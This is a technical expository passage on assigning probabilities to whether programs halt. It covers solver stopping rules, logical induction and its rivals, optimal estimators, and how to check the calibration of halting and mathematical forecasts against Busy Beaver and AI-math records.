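A solver that runs until it reaches a tolerance might never halt. Vyas and colleagues write conjugate gradients as an endless loop that exits only when the mismatch between the two sides of the equations is less than ε times the size of the right-hand side. If the right-hand side is all zeros, the mismatch would have to be less than 0, so the loop can never exit, even though the solution is obviously zero.

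The Gauss–Seidel example can also run forever. If we list the two equations in the opposite order, the solver calculates x from x + 2y = 4 and y from 2x + y = 5. Starting from y = 0, it gives y = −3, −15, −63 and so on, with the error growing by a factor of 4 on each pass. The standard deviation grows by the same factor, so the posterior stays calibrated but becomes too wide to be useful.

In both orders, a few passes are enough to predict the outcome, because the change in y from one pass to the next either shrinks or grows by a factor of 4. In the first order, the error in y will be below one in a million after ten passes, while in the second it will never fall that low. For the Turing machines in earlier sections, there is usually no such measure of how far they are from halting.

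For some larger solvers we can use statistics. *Universality in Numerical Computations with Random Data* (2014) examines six standard algorithms on random data, using "halting time" for the number of passes a solver needs to reach its tolerance. For large problems, halting times adjusted for their average and spread follow the same curve whatever distribution the data came from. The average and spread are then enough to give the whole survival function S(t).

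The mean and standard deviation of a solver's running time limit the probability of a very long run, even when the exact distribution is unknown. If a solver that halts takes 50 passes on average, with a standard deviation of 5, then by Chebyshev's inequality at most 1% of halting runs last 100 passes or more. If a run is still going after 100 passes, a prior credence of 0.99 that it will halt should therefore fall to about 0.5 or less.

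Smoothness can also supply a tail. Weiland and colleagues cite a theorem that, for well-spread evaluation points, gives the rate at which the error of Bayesian quadrature shrinks. For one suitably smooth class of functions of a single variable, the error after n evaluations is at most C/n³, where C depends on the function. Suppose a program's stopping test uses a quantity with this limit and the program halts once the quantity is below ε. It must then halt by the time n³ exceeds C/ε, so

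S(n) ≤ P(C ≥ εn³).

If we know how C varies across the problems we meet, we can bound the tail. With ten variables and the same smoothness parameter, the rate in the theorem slows to n^(−3/4). Making the bound a thousand times smaller then takes 10,000 times as many evaluations, compared with 10 times as many for one variable.

An arbitrary program comes with no smoothness assumption, and we can see the problem this causes by expressing a halting question as the area under a curve. For any Turing machine, we define a curve g on the interval from 0 to 1. If the machine never halts, g is 0 everywhere. If it halts at step t, g has a triangular spike of area 1 between 2^(−(t+1)) and 2^(−t) and is 0 elsewhere. We can compute g at any point by running the machine for a limited number of steps. The total area under g is 1 if the machine halts and 0 if it runs forever.

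The five-state machine our colleague sent us halts after 47,176,870 steps. With 100 panels, the smallest point we check above 0 is x = 0.01, which requires running the machine for only six steps. Every height we compute is 0, so the posterior for the area has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.0029. It gives a probability of about 10^(−6,500) that the area is more than 1/2, but the true area is 1. Rescaling makes this worse, because all three methods set σ² to 0, and the posterior then assigns probability 1 to an area of 0.

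The bound based on ‖g‖ still holds. But for a machine that halts at step t, ‖g‖ is 2^((3t + 7)/2), so we would need to know when the machine halts before we could use the bound to find out whether it does.

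## Keeping probabilities consistent while reasoning continues: logical induction and its rivals

Each method so far gives a probability for one program, or a distribution for one number. But halting questions are often connected, and settling one six-state holdout can settle others. If two machines must either both halt or both run forever, they should have the same probability of halting. A machine also can't be more likely to halt within a million steps than to halt at all. A reasoner with thousands of such probabilities has to keep them consistent and revise them together as new proofs arrive.

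Complete consistency would require logical omniscience, so a theory for limited reasoners needs a weaker standard that still rules out credences a little thought would improve.

### Earlier proposals

Haim Gaifman's 2004 proposal requires consistency only within a limited set of statements that the reasoner is currently considering. This makes consistency computationally feasible, but it barely constrains the credences. If the set is small enough, the reasoner can consistently assign a credence of either 0.001 or 0.9 to the Goldbach machine halting.

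Other proposals define ideal credences for every statement and have a program approach them over time. In 2012 Abram Demski described a process that draws statements at random, favouring short ones, and keeps each one that does not contradict those already kept. The probability of a statement is the chance that the process eventually keeps it. A program can approximate these probabilities, but it can never determine how close its approximations are.

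In 2013 Marcus Hutter, John Lloyd and others added the natural requirement that a reasoner's credence in a universal claim should approach 1 as it checks more and more cases and finds no exception. For a machine that runs forever, the credence that it halts should then shrink to 0 as the run continues. But Will Sawin and Demski proved that no program can even approximate the probabilities this group defined, as Garrabrant and colleagues recount in *Logical Induction*.

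Approaching the right limit is also a weak requirement. A reasoner could assign probability 1 to two incompatible claims about a program's output until the program finishes, and still converge to the correct probabilities.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, want a program to make good guesses before the answer is available. Their example is a sequence of powers of 3 that begins with 27 and 7,625,597,484,987. The third number is a tower of 7.6 trillion 3s, and nobody is likely to ever learn its first digit. About 30.1% of powers of 3 start with a 1, a pattern called Benford's law, so 0.301 is a sensible credence that the third number does. A program passes the Benford test if its credence that the nth number starts with a 1 tends to log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301, as n grows.

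A programmer could write 0.301 into the program, so the paper also defines a general version. In that version, the program must find the right frequency for every list of statements whose share of truths is stable and is the same in every quickly recognisable part.

The algorithm that passes this version automates the choice of a reference class, which we made by judgement when picking a starting probability. It tries short programs that pick out classes containing the statement, and tests each candidate credence p on parts of those classes. The penalty for p is the larger of two numbers: the length in bits of the program that defines the class, and

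|F − p| × √Q / (K × √(ln ln Q)),

where Q is the number of settled cases in the part, F is the share of them that are true, and K is the length of the program that picks out the part. The algorithm chooses the p whose worst penalty is smallest.

Suppose the class takes 20 bits to define, the part takes 10, and 30% of the part's 10,000 settled cases are true. For p = 0.5 the second number is 1.3, which is less than 20, so the test gives the algorithm no reason to prefer 0.3 to 0.5, even though the observed share is 40 standard errors below 0.5. The test starts to count against 0.5 only after about 2.7 million settled cases. According to the paper, the algorithm's main drawback is instead that it is not designed to satisfy the probability axioms, even in the limit.

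### Swaying a reasoner with true theorems

A reasoner can combine consistency with learning by starting with credences that obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not", then using Bayes' theorem to update on each newly proved theorem. But in 2016 Demski showed that anyone who controls which theorems the reasoner sees can push its credence in an unsettled statement as low or as high as they like, without showing it anything false.

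Let A be the statement that a certain machine halts. The adversary finds a theorem B that the reasoner thinks unlikely if A is true, and shows it a proof of "if A, then B". This is a theorem too, because B is true whatever the machine does. If A is false, "if A, then B" holds automatically, so the reasoner gives it probability 1 in that case. If A is true, its probability is P(B given A). By Bayes' theorem,

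odds of halting after = odds before × P(B given A).

If P(B given A) is 0.4, a credence of 0.5 falls to 0.29. Ten theorems with conditional probabilities of at most 1/2 would push it below 0.001. The adversary pushes it up again by proving statements of the form "if the machine runs forever, then C".

The adversary can always find another theorem B for which P(B given A) is at most 1/2. If there were none, every theorem would have a probability above 1/2 given A. The probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, so every statement that the axioms refute would have a probability below 1/2. We could then separate the provable statements from the refutable ones by computing these probabilities, which no program can do for arithmetic.

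The reasoner goes wrong by treating each theorem as if nobody had selected it. The colleague's five-state machine raised a similar problem, since the right credence depended on how the colleague had picked the machine. In 2018 Sam Eisenstat found a way to avoid the swings. The reasoner uses a model of how theorems come to appear, and updates on the fact that a particular theorem has appeared.

### A market in mathematical statements

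Logical induction solves the problem differently. It treats credences as prices in a market and requires that nobody can make unlimited money from them. The market has five parts:

1. **A source of proofs.** Each day a program called the deductive process adds a finite number of theorems to a list. For example, the list on day n could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters.
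2. **Prices.** Each day the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every statement. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so the price is the reasoner's credence.
3. **Traders.** A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell, given all the prices so far. Its computing time on day n can be at most some fixed power of n, and a small change in prices may cause only a small change in its orders.
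4. **Possible worlds.** A world assigns "true" or "false" to every statement. It is still possible on day n if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem on the list true. We value a trader's cash and shares separately in each possible world.
5. **Exploitation.** A trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and all possible worlds, never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit.

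A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it.

The possible worlds let traders correct prices even for statements that nobody can settle. Suppose shares in "this machine halts" cost 20 cents and shares in "this machine runs forever" cost 30 cents. A trader can buy one of each for 50 cents, and the pair is worth $1 in every possible world. If the prices never changed, the trader could exploit the market by repeating this every day, so the sum of the prices must approach $1. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market paying out only on proofs would estimate whether a statement is provable. For a machine with no proof either way, both shares would be worthless in such a market.

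Another simple trader defeats Demski's adversary. It buys one share in A when the price is below 0.4 and sells it when the price is above 0.6. Each purchase and sale earns at least 20 cents, and the trader never risks more than 40 cents. If the price crossed this range infinitely often, the trader would exploit the market. The same argument works for any range, so every price must eventually settle whatever order the proofs arrive in, even if the adversary is a program that reads each day's prices before choosing what to prove next. The adversary can still cause temporary swings, and it may affect where the price of an unprovable statement settles.

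### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this definition. It is based on setting prices at which the traders' combined orders cancel out.

Consider one statement and two traders. The first wants to buy 0.6 − p shares at price p, and the second wants 0.8 − p, with negative numbers meaning sales. If the algorithm gives them weights of 1/2 and 1/4, it needs a price for which

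½(0.6 − p) + ¼(0.8 − p) = 0,

which gives p = 0.667. At that price, the second trader buys a thirtieth of a share from the first. If somebody later proves the statement, the second trader gains about a cent and the first loses the same amount. A trader that keeps losing runs out of money and stops affecting prices.

The full algorithm repeats these steps every day:

1. It takes the first n traders on a list of all possible traders and makes copies of each with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down each copy's orders so that the copy cannot lose more than its budget in any world that is still possible.
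2. It adds up all the orders, giving trader k with a budget of b dollars a weight of 2^(−k−b).
3. It searches for prices at which the combined order would gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world.

Suitable prices always exist because orders change continuously with prices. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, there are prices at which the combined order buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot profit. The algorithm looks for fractions close enough to those prices.

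Over all days, the combined order gains less than ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, or $1. If any single trader could make unlimited profits, its share of the combined order would too. The other traders' budgets limit their combined weighted losses to $2, so the combined order would also make unlimited profits, contradicting the $1 limit.

### Three theorems about halting

Garrabrant and colleagues prove three theorems, each of which concerns an endless list of machines, paired with inputs, that a fast program writes out. Pₙ gives the probabilities the inductor assigns on day n. The theorems assume that the axioms behind the deductive process are consistent and strong enough to describe any computation.

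- **Halting patterns.** If every machine on the list halts on its input, then Pₙ(machine n halts) tends to 1.
- **Provable non-halting patterns.** If the axioms prove of each machine that it never halts on its input, then Pₙ(machine n halts) tends to 0.
- **Not expecting a halt.** If no machine on the list halts on its input, with or without a proof, then for every computable function f, Pₙ(machine n halts within f(n) steps) tends to 0.

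The list must be quick to write out, but the machines on it can run for any length of time. On the earlier list, where program n counts up to 2ⁿ and stops, a logical inductor's credence on day n that program n halts tends to 1 as n grows. It becomes confident long before anyone could finish running the programs.

To see why the first theorem holds, suppose the price of "machine n halts" on day n is below 0.90 on infinitely many days. Consider a trader that owns at most one unsettled share at a time. When this limit allows, it buys shares in that day's statement: none at 95 cents or above, one at 90 cents or below, and a fraction in between. It then waits. The machine halts, and its finite run is a proof, so the deductive process eventually lists the statement and the share is worth $1. The trader gains at least 5 cents per share and can then buy again.

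The trader never has more than 95 cents at risk, and it buys infinitely often, so its profits grow without bound. No trader can exploit a logical inductor, so the price can be below 0.90 on only finitely many of those days. The same is true of any other level below 1.

The second theorem follows in the same way from a trader that sells shares. For the third, running a machine for f(n) steps proves that it does not halt within that time, so the trader can also sell shares in the claim that it does. The function f can be any computable function, even one that grows as fast as a tower of n 10s, but not the Busy Beaver function, which is uncomputable.

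An inductor has to satisfy all three theorems at once, which rules out always answering 1 (this satisfies only the first) or always answering 0 (this satisfies only the other two). If the list mixes halting machines with machines that provably never halt, and a fast test separates them, the inductor learns to use the test. If no fast test does better than guessing and a stable 27% of the machines halt, the price tends to the base rate, 0.27. If a fast program lists pairs of machines that provably either both halt or both run forever, the difference between their prices tends to 0.

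### Machines that run forever without a proof

The theorems do not settle the price of "it halts" when a machine runs forever but the axioms cannot prove that it does. In that case, a logical inductor's price converges to a number above 0. With survival updating, by contrast, the credence shrinks to 0 for every machine that runs forever, as long as S(t) also shrinks to 0.

Here too, the proof uses a trader, which spends up to 50 cents on one share in "the machine halts" when the price falls below 1/2, up to 25 cents on a second when the price falls below 1/4, and so on. If the price tended to 0, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares for at most $1. The axioms never rule out worlds where the machine halts, and in those worlds the shares would be worth an unlimited amount. The trader would exploit the market, so the price cannot tend to 0.

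The best-known examples are machines that halt only if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is inconsistent. BusyBeaverWiki's *Talk:Logical independence* explains that most of them list the theorems of a slightly weaker system, ZF without the axiom of regularity, and halt if they find a contradiction. That system is consistent exactly when ZFC is. So if ZFC is consistent, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that ZFC cannot prove that such a machine runs forever.

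In 2016 *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* presented a machine with 7,910 states that ZFC cannot prove runs forever. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists much smaller ones:

| Date | States | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August 2025 | 432 | Andrew J. Wade |
| 11 October 2026 | 335 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 13 October 2026 | 254 | Mira, using ChatGPT |
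| 19 October 2026 | 230 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT |
| 21 October 2026 | 215 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

The last three have formal proofs in Rocq, written with help from Claude. It follows that ZFC cannot prove the value of BB(215).

Suppose a logical inductor takes its theorems from ZFC, and ZFC proves no false statements about halting. The probability the inductor assigns to "the 215-state machine halts" then converges to a limit strictly between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this limit is at least C × 2^(−κ), where κ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the statement and C is an unspecified constant. Writing out the machine's 430 table entries takes about 4,190 bits, so the guaranteed minimum is roughly C × 10^(−1,262). A similar bound keeps the limit below 1. The limit could therefore be one half, or too small for any forecaster to notice.

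The third theorem shows that the same inductor becomes almost certain that the machine will not halt within any computable time limit. In ordinary probability, the chance that a machine ever halts is the limit of its chance of halting within t steps as t grows. Here the chance of halting within t steps tends to 0 for every t, but the chance of halting at all does not. The difference comes from worlds in which the machine halts after a "non-standard" number of steps, larger than 1, 2, 3 and every other ordinary number. ZFC cannot exclude these worlds, although no real run could halt after such a number of steps.

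For predicting whether the machine will stop after some ordinary number of steps, survival updating has the right limit and the inductor does not. But the inductor also has to keep its credences in halting consistent with its credences in every other statement of arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can achieve this consistency in the limit and also become certain of every universal claim that has no exceptions, which is what Hutter and Lloyd's group wanted. Survival updating avoids the conflict because it covers only halting statements.

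The positive limit also lets a mathematician who comes to accept a new axiom keep the old credences and condition on the axiom, which would be impossible if the axiom's price had already reached 0. Dividing the price of "X and Y" by the price of Y gives a conditional price for X, and the conditional prices form a logical inductor for the original axioms plus Y. If Y is "ZFC is consistent", the conditional price of a halt tends to 0.

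Which machines are affected depends on the axioms. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a report that on 16 November a contributor used GPT-6 Astra to find a 192-state machine that halts if and only if New Foundations, a set theory different from ZFC, is inconsistent. ZFC can prove that New Foundations is consistent, but Peano arithmetic cannot. An inductor that takes its theorems from ZFC would therefore lower its probability that this machine halts towards 0, while one that uses Peano arithmetic would settle on a probability above 0. Even with stronger axioms, other machines still have this problem. In February 2026, BusyBeaverWiki reported a 493-state machine whose halting ZFC cannot settle even with an added axiom about very large infinite sets.

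### What the guarantees are worth

All three halting theorems concern infinite lists, so they guarantee nothing about a single machine on a particular day or about the 33 billion six-state machines, which form a finite list. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we set all its prices on day 23 to 0. We could replace its first 10¹⁰⁰ days of prices with random numbers and every theorem would still hold.

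For a single machine that halts, the price does tend to 1, but no program can calculate in general how long this will take. Suppose a program could calculate, for any statement and any margin ε, a day after which the price stays above 1 − ε if the statement is provable. To decide whether a machine halts, we would run it while searching for a margin ε and a day after the calculated one on which the price is 1 − ε or less. If the machine halts, the run shows this. If it doesn't, the price settles below 1 (assuming the axioms prove no false halting claims), so the search eventually finds such a day. We would then have solved the halting problem, which no program can do.

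We can get a limit on the number of mistakes from the algorithm's weights. The combined order gains less than $1, and the other traders' losses cost it at most $2, so trader k with a budget of b dollars can earn no more than

3 × 2^(k+b) dollars.

The trader from the halting theorem needs a budget of $1 and earns at least 5 cents per share. If it is number 1,000 on the list, the limit allows it to buy about 10³⁰³ underpriced shares before the market must correct itself, compared with 960 shares if it is number 3. A short list of well-chosen traders would therefore give a much more useful guarantee, but only against the patterns those traders can detect.

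Running time is just as serious a problem. To check whether prices are acceptable, the algorithm considers every combination of truth values for the statements in the day's orders. Even 300 unrelated statements have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, and the algorithm may have to repeat the check for a huge number of possible prices.

Garrabrant and colleagues accept these criticisms and say that logical inductors are not intended for practical use. They compare the algorithm with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 ideal method of prediction, which considers every computable hypothesis. Nobody can run Solomonoff's method, but practical methods that combine many weighted predictors share its basic idea. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest trying a small market with very fast traders and approximate prices in a limited area of mathematics, but leave open whether it would work well.

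Mixing several possible sources of programs already gives us a simple method of this kind for halting forecasts. Its guarantee applies from the first forecast, and it takes almost no computation. A market could add consistency between related statements. For example, if two machines must either both halt or both run forever, it could detect when two forecasters have given them different credences.

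The main lasting contribution of logical induction is probably its definition of good reasoning. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, contrasts logical induction with programs that act only if they find a proof within a fixed budget. Such programs treat all unproved statements alike, as our deciders do when they return "unknown", whereas a logical inductor can become more or less confident in a statement while the search for a proof continues.

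### Optimal estimators

A rival theory starts with a family of questions instead of a growing list of proofs. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy 2016, later joined by Alexander Appel as co-author) treats the answer to a question that is too hard to compute as a random quantity with an expected value. The theory assumes a known probability distribution over questions, such as halting questions about machines drawn at random from a class. An estimator is a fast program that gives a number for each question. It is optimal if no other fast program has an average squared error lower by more than a negligible amount, which shrinks to 0 as the questions get larger.

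For yes-or-no questions, the average squared error is the Brier score, so an optimal estimator is one whose Brier score no fast program can noticeably improve. This rules out any large error that a fast program could detect. Suppose a fast test picks out 20% of the machines, and on those machines the estimates are too high by 0.1 on average. Subtracting 0.1 from each of them would improve the overall Brier score by

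0.2 × 0.1² = 0.002.

If 0.002 is more than the negligible amount, the original estimator was not optimal. In general, for any group of questions that a fast test can pick out, the group's share of all the questions multiplied by the square of an optimal estimator's average error on that group must be negligible.

Kosoy proves that optimal estimators exist under certain conditions and that they obey close counterparts of many laws of ordinary probability. The theory suits a forecaster who will face many questions drawn from one known distribution. Like logical induction, it provides guarantees only in the limit, as questions grow larger, and not for any particular machine. The guarantees also depend on the distribution, so an estimator that is optimal for randomly chosen machines could do badly on six-state holdouts.

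Neither theory tells a reasoner how to spend limited computing time. Garrabrant and colleagues note that there is no obvious way to make their algorithm concentrate on one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) deals with choices rather than credences. Its agent faces an endless series of decisions and learns the reward from each option it chooses. The agent must not overestimate its rewards in the long run. If a fast program keeps predicting that some other option would give a higher reward, the agent must keep testing that program's recommendations unless the predictions turn out to be false.

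Suppose that each day the agent can take either 30 cents or a bet that pays $1 if the next program on a list halts. If 40% of the programs halt and no fast program can detect a pattern in which ones do, a program that promises 40 cents from the bet will survive the tests, and the agent must learn to bet on most days. As with logical induction, the theory gives no bound on how long this takes.

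## Checking whether halting forecasts are calibrated

Logical inductors and optimal estimators have guarantees only in the limit, so we have to judge a forecaster's actual credences by their record. This is simple for weather because we can take every day that was given a 30% chance of rain and count how many were wet. Halting forecasts are harder to check because running a program can confirm that it halts, but confirming that it never halts requires a proof, which may not exist. For example, Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts, has a market called *Is it possible to prove which Busy Beaver number is the highest*, meaning the highest that can be determined. Under its rules, the market "stays open forever" if nothing is provable either way.

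### Settled programs are a biased sample

Suppose 5% of 1,000 holdouts halt, and a forecaster correctly gives each a credence of 0.05. Over the next few years, researchers settle 60% of the machines that halt but only 20% of those that run forever.

| | Halt | Run forever | Share that halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All holdouts | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Settled | 30 | 190 | 13.6% |
| Still unsettled | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |

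Anyone who checks the forecaster against the 220 settled machines will conclude that its forecast of 0.05 was much too low. If they then use 13.6% for the unsettled machines, their estimate will be too high by a factor of five.

Scoring rules don't help, because on the settled machines alone a constant forecast of 0.136 gets a better Brier score (0.118) than the honest forecast of 0.05 (0.125). *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same problem for financial crises and other extreme events. If people examine forecasts only after a crisis, forecasters have an incentive to exaggerate the chance of one.

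The remedy is to weight each settled machine by 1 divided by its chance of being settled. The 30 halting machines then count as 30/0.6 = 50 and the 190 others as 190/0.2 = 950, which gives back the true 5%. We only need the ratio of the two chances:

odds of halting in the whole list = odds among settled machines / (chance of settling a halting machine / chance of settling one that runs forever).

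Here that is (30/190)/3, or about 0.053, which is a probability of 5%.

The ratio is hard to find. We can't calculate it from the settled machines, because we don't know how many of the other 780 halt. Without further assumptions, the overall share that halts could be anything from 3%, if none of the 780 do, to 81%, if all of them do. We could estimate the ratio from a class that is now fully settled, such as the five-state machines, by reconstructing which of them people had settled at some earlier date. But the ratio may be quite different for six-state machines.

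For the six-state holdouts, we don't know whether the settled machines overstate or understate the share that halt. Of the 297 that left the list between July and September 2026, about 3% halt. The true share would be about 1% if halting machines were three times as likely to be settled as the others, and nearly 10% if they were a third as likely. Running a machine usually settles the halting cases first, but by February 2026 volunteers had already run most of these holdouts for at least 10¹³ steps, according to BusyBeaverWiki, so any that halt may now be as hard to settle as the rest.

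Weighting cannot correct for a group that has no chance of being settled. The n-gram decider in the BB(5) proof settled about six million machines, all of which run forever, and left the 183 that halt unsettled. Weighting the settled machines cannot account for those 183, because none of them are in the sample.

The correction works best when whoever runs the test also controls the selection. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tests language models on forecasts about simulated worlds, using questions chosen to cover a wide spread of true probabilities. Its designers know how many candidate questions each group had, so they can weight each question by the number available in its group divided by the number selected. On one set of 750 questions, this weighting reduced systematic bias's share of the models' excess error from 29% to 21%. However, weighting within a set cannot undo the choice of which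 questions went into it.

### Questions with a deadline

A simpler solution is to ask whether a program halts within a fixed number of steps, such as 10¹², because we can always find the answer by running it for that many steps.

A calibration check should leave out every question whose deadline has not passed, even if the program has already halted. If we ask whether programs will halt within 10¹² steps but have so far run them for only 10¹¹, the only answers we have are "yes". Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each of 100,000 events. The forecasts still looked too low at every check made before the last deadline. Lehmann found the same effect in 2,018 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Only 35 had resolved early and had deadlines still in the future, but including them raised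 the observed frequency of events, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points.

Lehmann recommends collecting a forecast for every date instead of a single deadline. For programs, the forecaster would state the probability of halting within 10⁶ steps, 10⁷ steps, and so on. We can then score the forecaster however far the programs have run.

We can use these questions to test the tail of the survival function directly. Suppose each of the 608 six-state holdouts listed in October 2026 has run for 10¹³ steps, and we give each a credence of 0.03 that it will ever halt. We should then expect about 16 of them to halt before step 10¹⁵ if the tail is t^(−1/2), but only about two if it is logarithmic. At a billion steps a second, the test would take about 19 years on one processor, or a week on a thousand.

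The test would provide much less evidence about whether the machines ever halt. One forecaster might give each machine a 0.03 chance of ever halting and expect an eighth of the eventual halts to come before step 10¹⁵, while another gives 0.3 and expects an eightieth. Both forecast a 0.00375 chance of a halt before the deadline, so no result could favour one over the other. For some Cryptids, the gap between the chance of ever halting and the chance of halting by the deadline is even wider. A forecaster could reasonably be almost certain that Lucy's Moonlight halts, and almost certain that it won't do so within any number of steps we could run.

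We can also forecast whether, by a deadline such as the end of 2030, someone will have proved that this machine halts, that it runs forever, or neither. This question always resolves and covers proofs of non-halting, but it combines uncertainty about the machine's behavior with uncertainty about whether researchers will find a proof in time.

### Building a reliability table

Once the questions resolve, a reliability table compares the credences with the outcomes:

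1. Fix the list of programs and the deadline, and record every credence before any outcome is known.
2. Sort the credences into bands. For holdouts, most credences will be close to 0, so the bands should be narrow there, for example 0.001 to 0.01 and 0.01 to 0.1.
3. In each band, compare the average credence with the share of programs that halted.

No one seems to have published such a table for halting forecasts, but there is a good one for a related question. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. It gave a probability for each on 12 August 2026 and worked on them until 1 September. An audit removed eight that had already been solved and five with faulty statements, which left 87:

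| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.000 |

The model's forecasts implied that it would solve about 54 problems, but it solved nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 every time. But it ranked the problems fairly well, since a randomly chosen success had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time. Replacing each stated probability with the share of problems solved in its band would give a rough but usable forecast for similar problems.

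A band with only a few cases gives an imprecise estimate of the success rate. In the 0.80–0.89 band, three of eight problems were solved, so the usual 95% interval for the success rate runs from 14% to 69%. This shows that 0.825 was too high, but the interval is too wide to establish the right figure. The top band contains only one problem, so it provides almost no evidence about calibration.

Brier scores from different lists are not comparable either, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out. A forecaster who always states a list's base rate scores 0.196 on the full list of five-state machines and about 0.00003 on the harder cases left after the loop stage. The second score is lower because almost all of those machines run forever, not because the forecaster is more skilful. A fair comparison tests both forecasters on the same machines and uses the base rate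 as a benchmark.

### How many cases a small credence needs

Say a forecaster gives each of 100 programs a 1% chance of halting. If the true rate is 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of them halts and a 37% chance that exactly one does. If the true rate is 2%, the chance that none halts is still 13%, so the result will rarely be strong evidence about whether the forecasts are calibrated.

Among 1,200 programs, we would expect 12 to halt if the rate is 1% and 24 if it is 2%. If we reject a forecast of 1% when 19 or more halt, we wrongly reject it about 4% of the time when the true rate is 1%, and correctly reject it about 87% of the time when the true rate is 2%. Distinguishing a small credence p from 2p in this way takes about 12/p programs. The list of 608 six-state holdouts is therefore too short to test any credence below about 2%, and testing the credence of 1 in 10,000 suggested for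 Antihydra would take about 120,000 comparable machines.

Those figures assume that the outcomes are independent, but researchers often settle holdouts in groups of similar machines. In September 2026, BusyBeaverWiki reported that mxdys had solved all 16 machines in one class of counters, and a later list that month removed another 31 counters with similar behaviour. If one idea settles 31 machines the same way, they may provide little more information about calibration than a single machine.

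When credences are very small, observing a halt is much more informative than observing none. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 1,000 programs a one in a million chance of halting. A single halt would be strong evidence against that credence, since the chance of seeing one would be only about 1 in 1,000 if the credence were right. But if none of the programs halts, we learn almost nothing, because that result has a probability of 0.999 if the credence is right and 0.905 if it is too low by a factor of 100.

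Mistakes in recording outcomes also affect calibration checks. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* cites an error rate of 1% to 5% for a system that resolved questions by automated web search. At 1%, a list of 1,000 programs that all run forever would appear to contain about ten that halt. Computer-checked proofs keep the error rate far lower for Turing machines, but even with them we can't test a probability of 10^(−28,723,042,565) by counting outcomes. We can only test the model that produced it on other predictions, as with Space Needle.

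### The record so far

The best record of checked halting forecasts comes from the five-state machines. Before the 2024 BB(5) proof, Aaronson recalled in *Busy Beaver Updates* a claim that only 25 of these machines remained to be analysed, with the "default guess" that all 25 ran forever. The proof showed that the guess was right. But even if the 25 machines were independent, 25 correct guesses would be compatible with a halting rate of up to about 11%.

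The six-state Cryptids have more explicit forecasts, since random models give almost all of them a halting probability close to 0 or 1. As of February 2026, none of the six-state Cryptids on BusyBeaverWiki's list had been settled. Even if all 16 confident forecasts on that list turned out to be correct, an error rate of up to about 17% would still be plausible.

Most prediction markets on Busy Beaver questions are about when people will find a proof, and few people trade on them. In May 2026, traders in Manifold's *Which Busy Beaver machine will be proven next?* gave 75% to machines with three states and three symbols, 19% to those with two states and five symbols, and 5% to six-state machines. In December 2025, traders in Manifold's *Will the exact value of Busy Beaver(6) be known before 2075?* put the chance at 33%. In another Manifold market, traders put the chance that someone will identify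 the longest-running seven-state machine by 2100 at 6%.

A Metaculus user asked one such question, *Will BB(5) be known by 2040?*, in February 2022, and it resolved in July 2024. The final forecast was 99%, but it may already reflect news of the proof. The question also resolved more than 15 years early, so by Lehmann's rule we should leave it out of any calibration check until 2040.

Forecasts about AI and mathematics have resolved faster. Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems* asked about a published collection of open research problems, with a deadline of 1 May 2026. Its 118 forecasters gave 29% to exactly two solutions and 8% to more than two, leaving about 63% for one or none, which was the right answer. By autumn, people and AI systems had solved ten of the 49 problems, five of them by AI alone, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026).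 The problems' proposers and referees had graded them in advance by importance:

| Grade | Posed | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 22 | 6 |
| Solid result | 18 | 2 |
| Major advance | 6 | 1 |
| Breakthrough | 3 | 1 |

The grades would have made poor forecasts of which problems would fall, though the last two rows are too small to say much.

When Manifold's market *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* was copied in December 2025, traders gave a 13% chance to a solution before 2027. Levent Alpöge, working with AI, settled two conjectures on the list in 2026, the Jacobian conjecture in July and the Riemann hypothesis in November. The rules require the AI to have done more than 90% of the work, so the outcome depends on how the market's creator judges each collaboration. Even a clear "yes" would be weak evidence of poor calibration, because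 it would be only one case and events with a 13% chance do happen.

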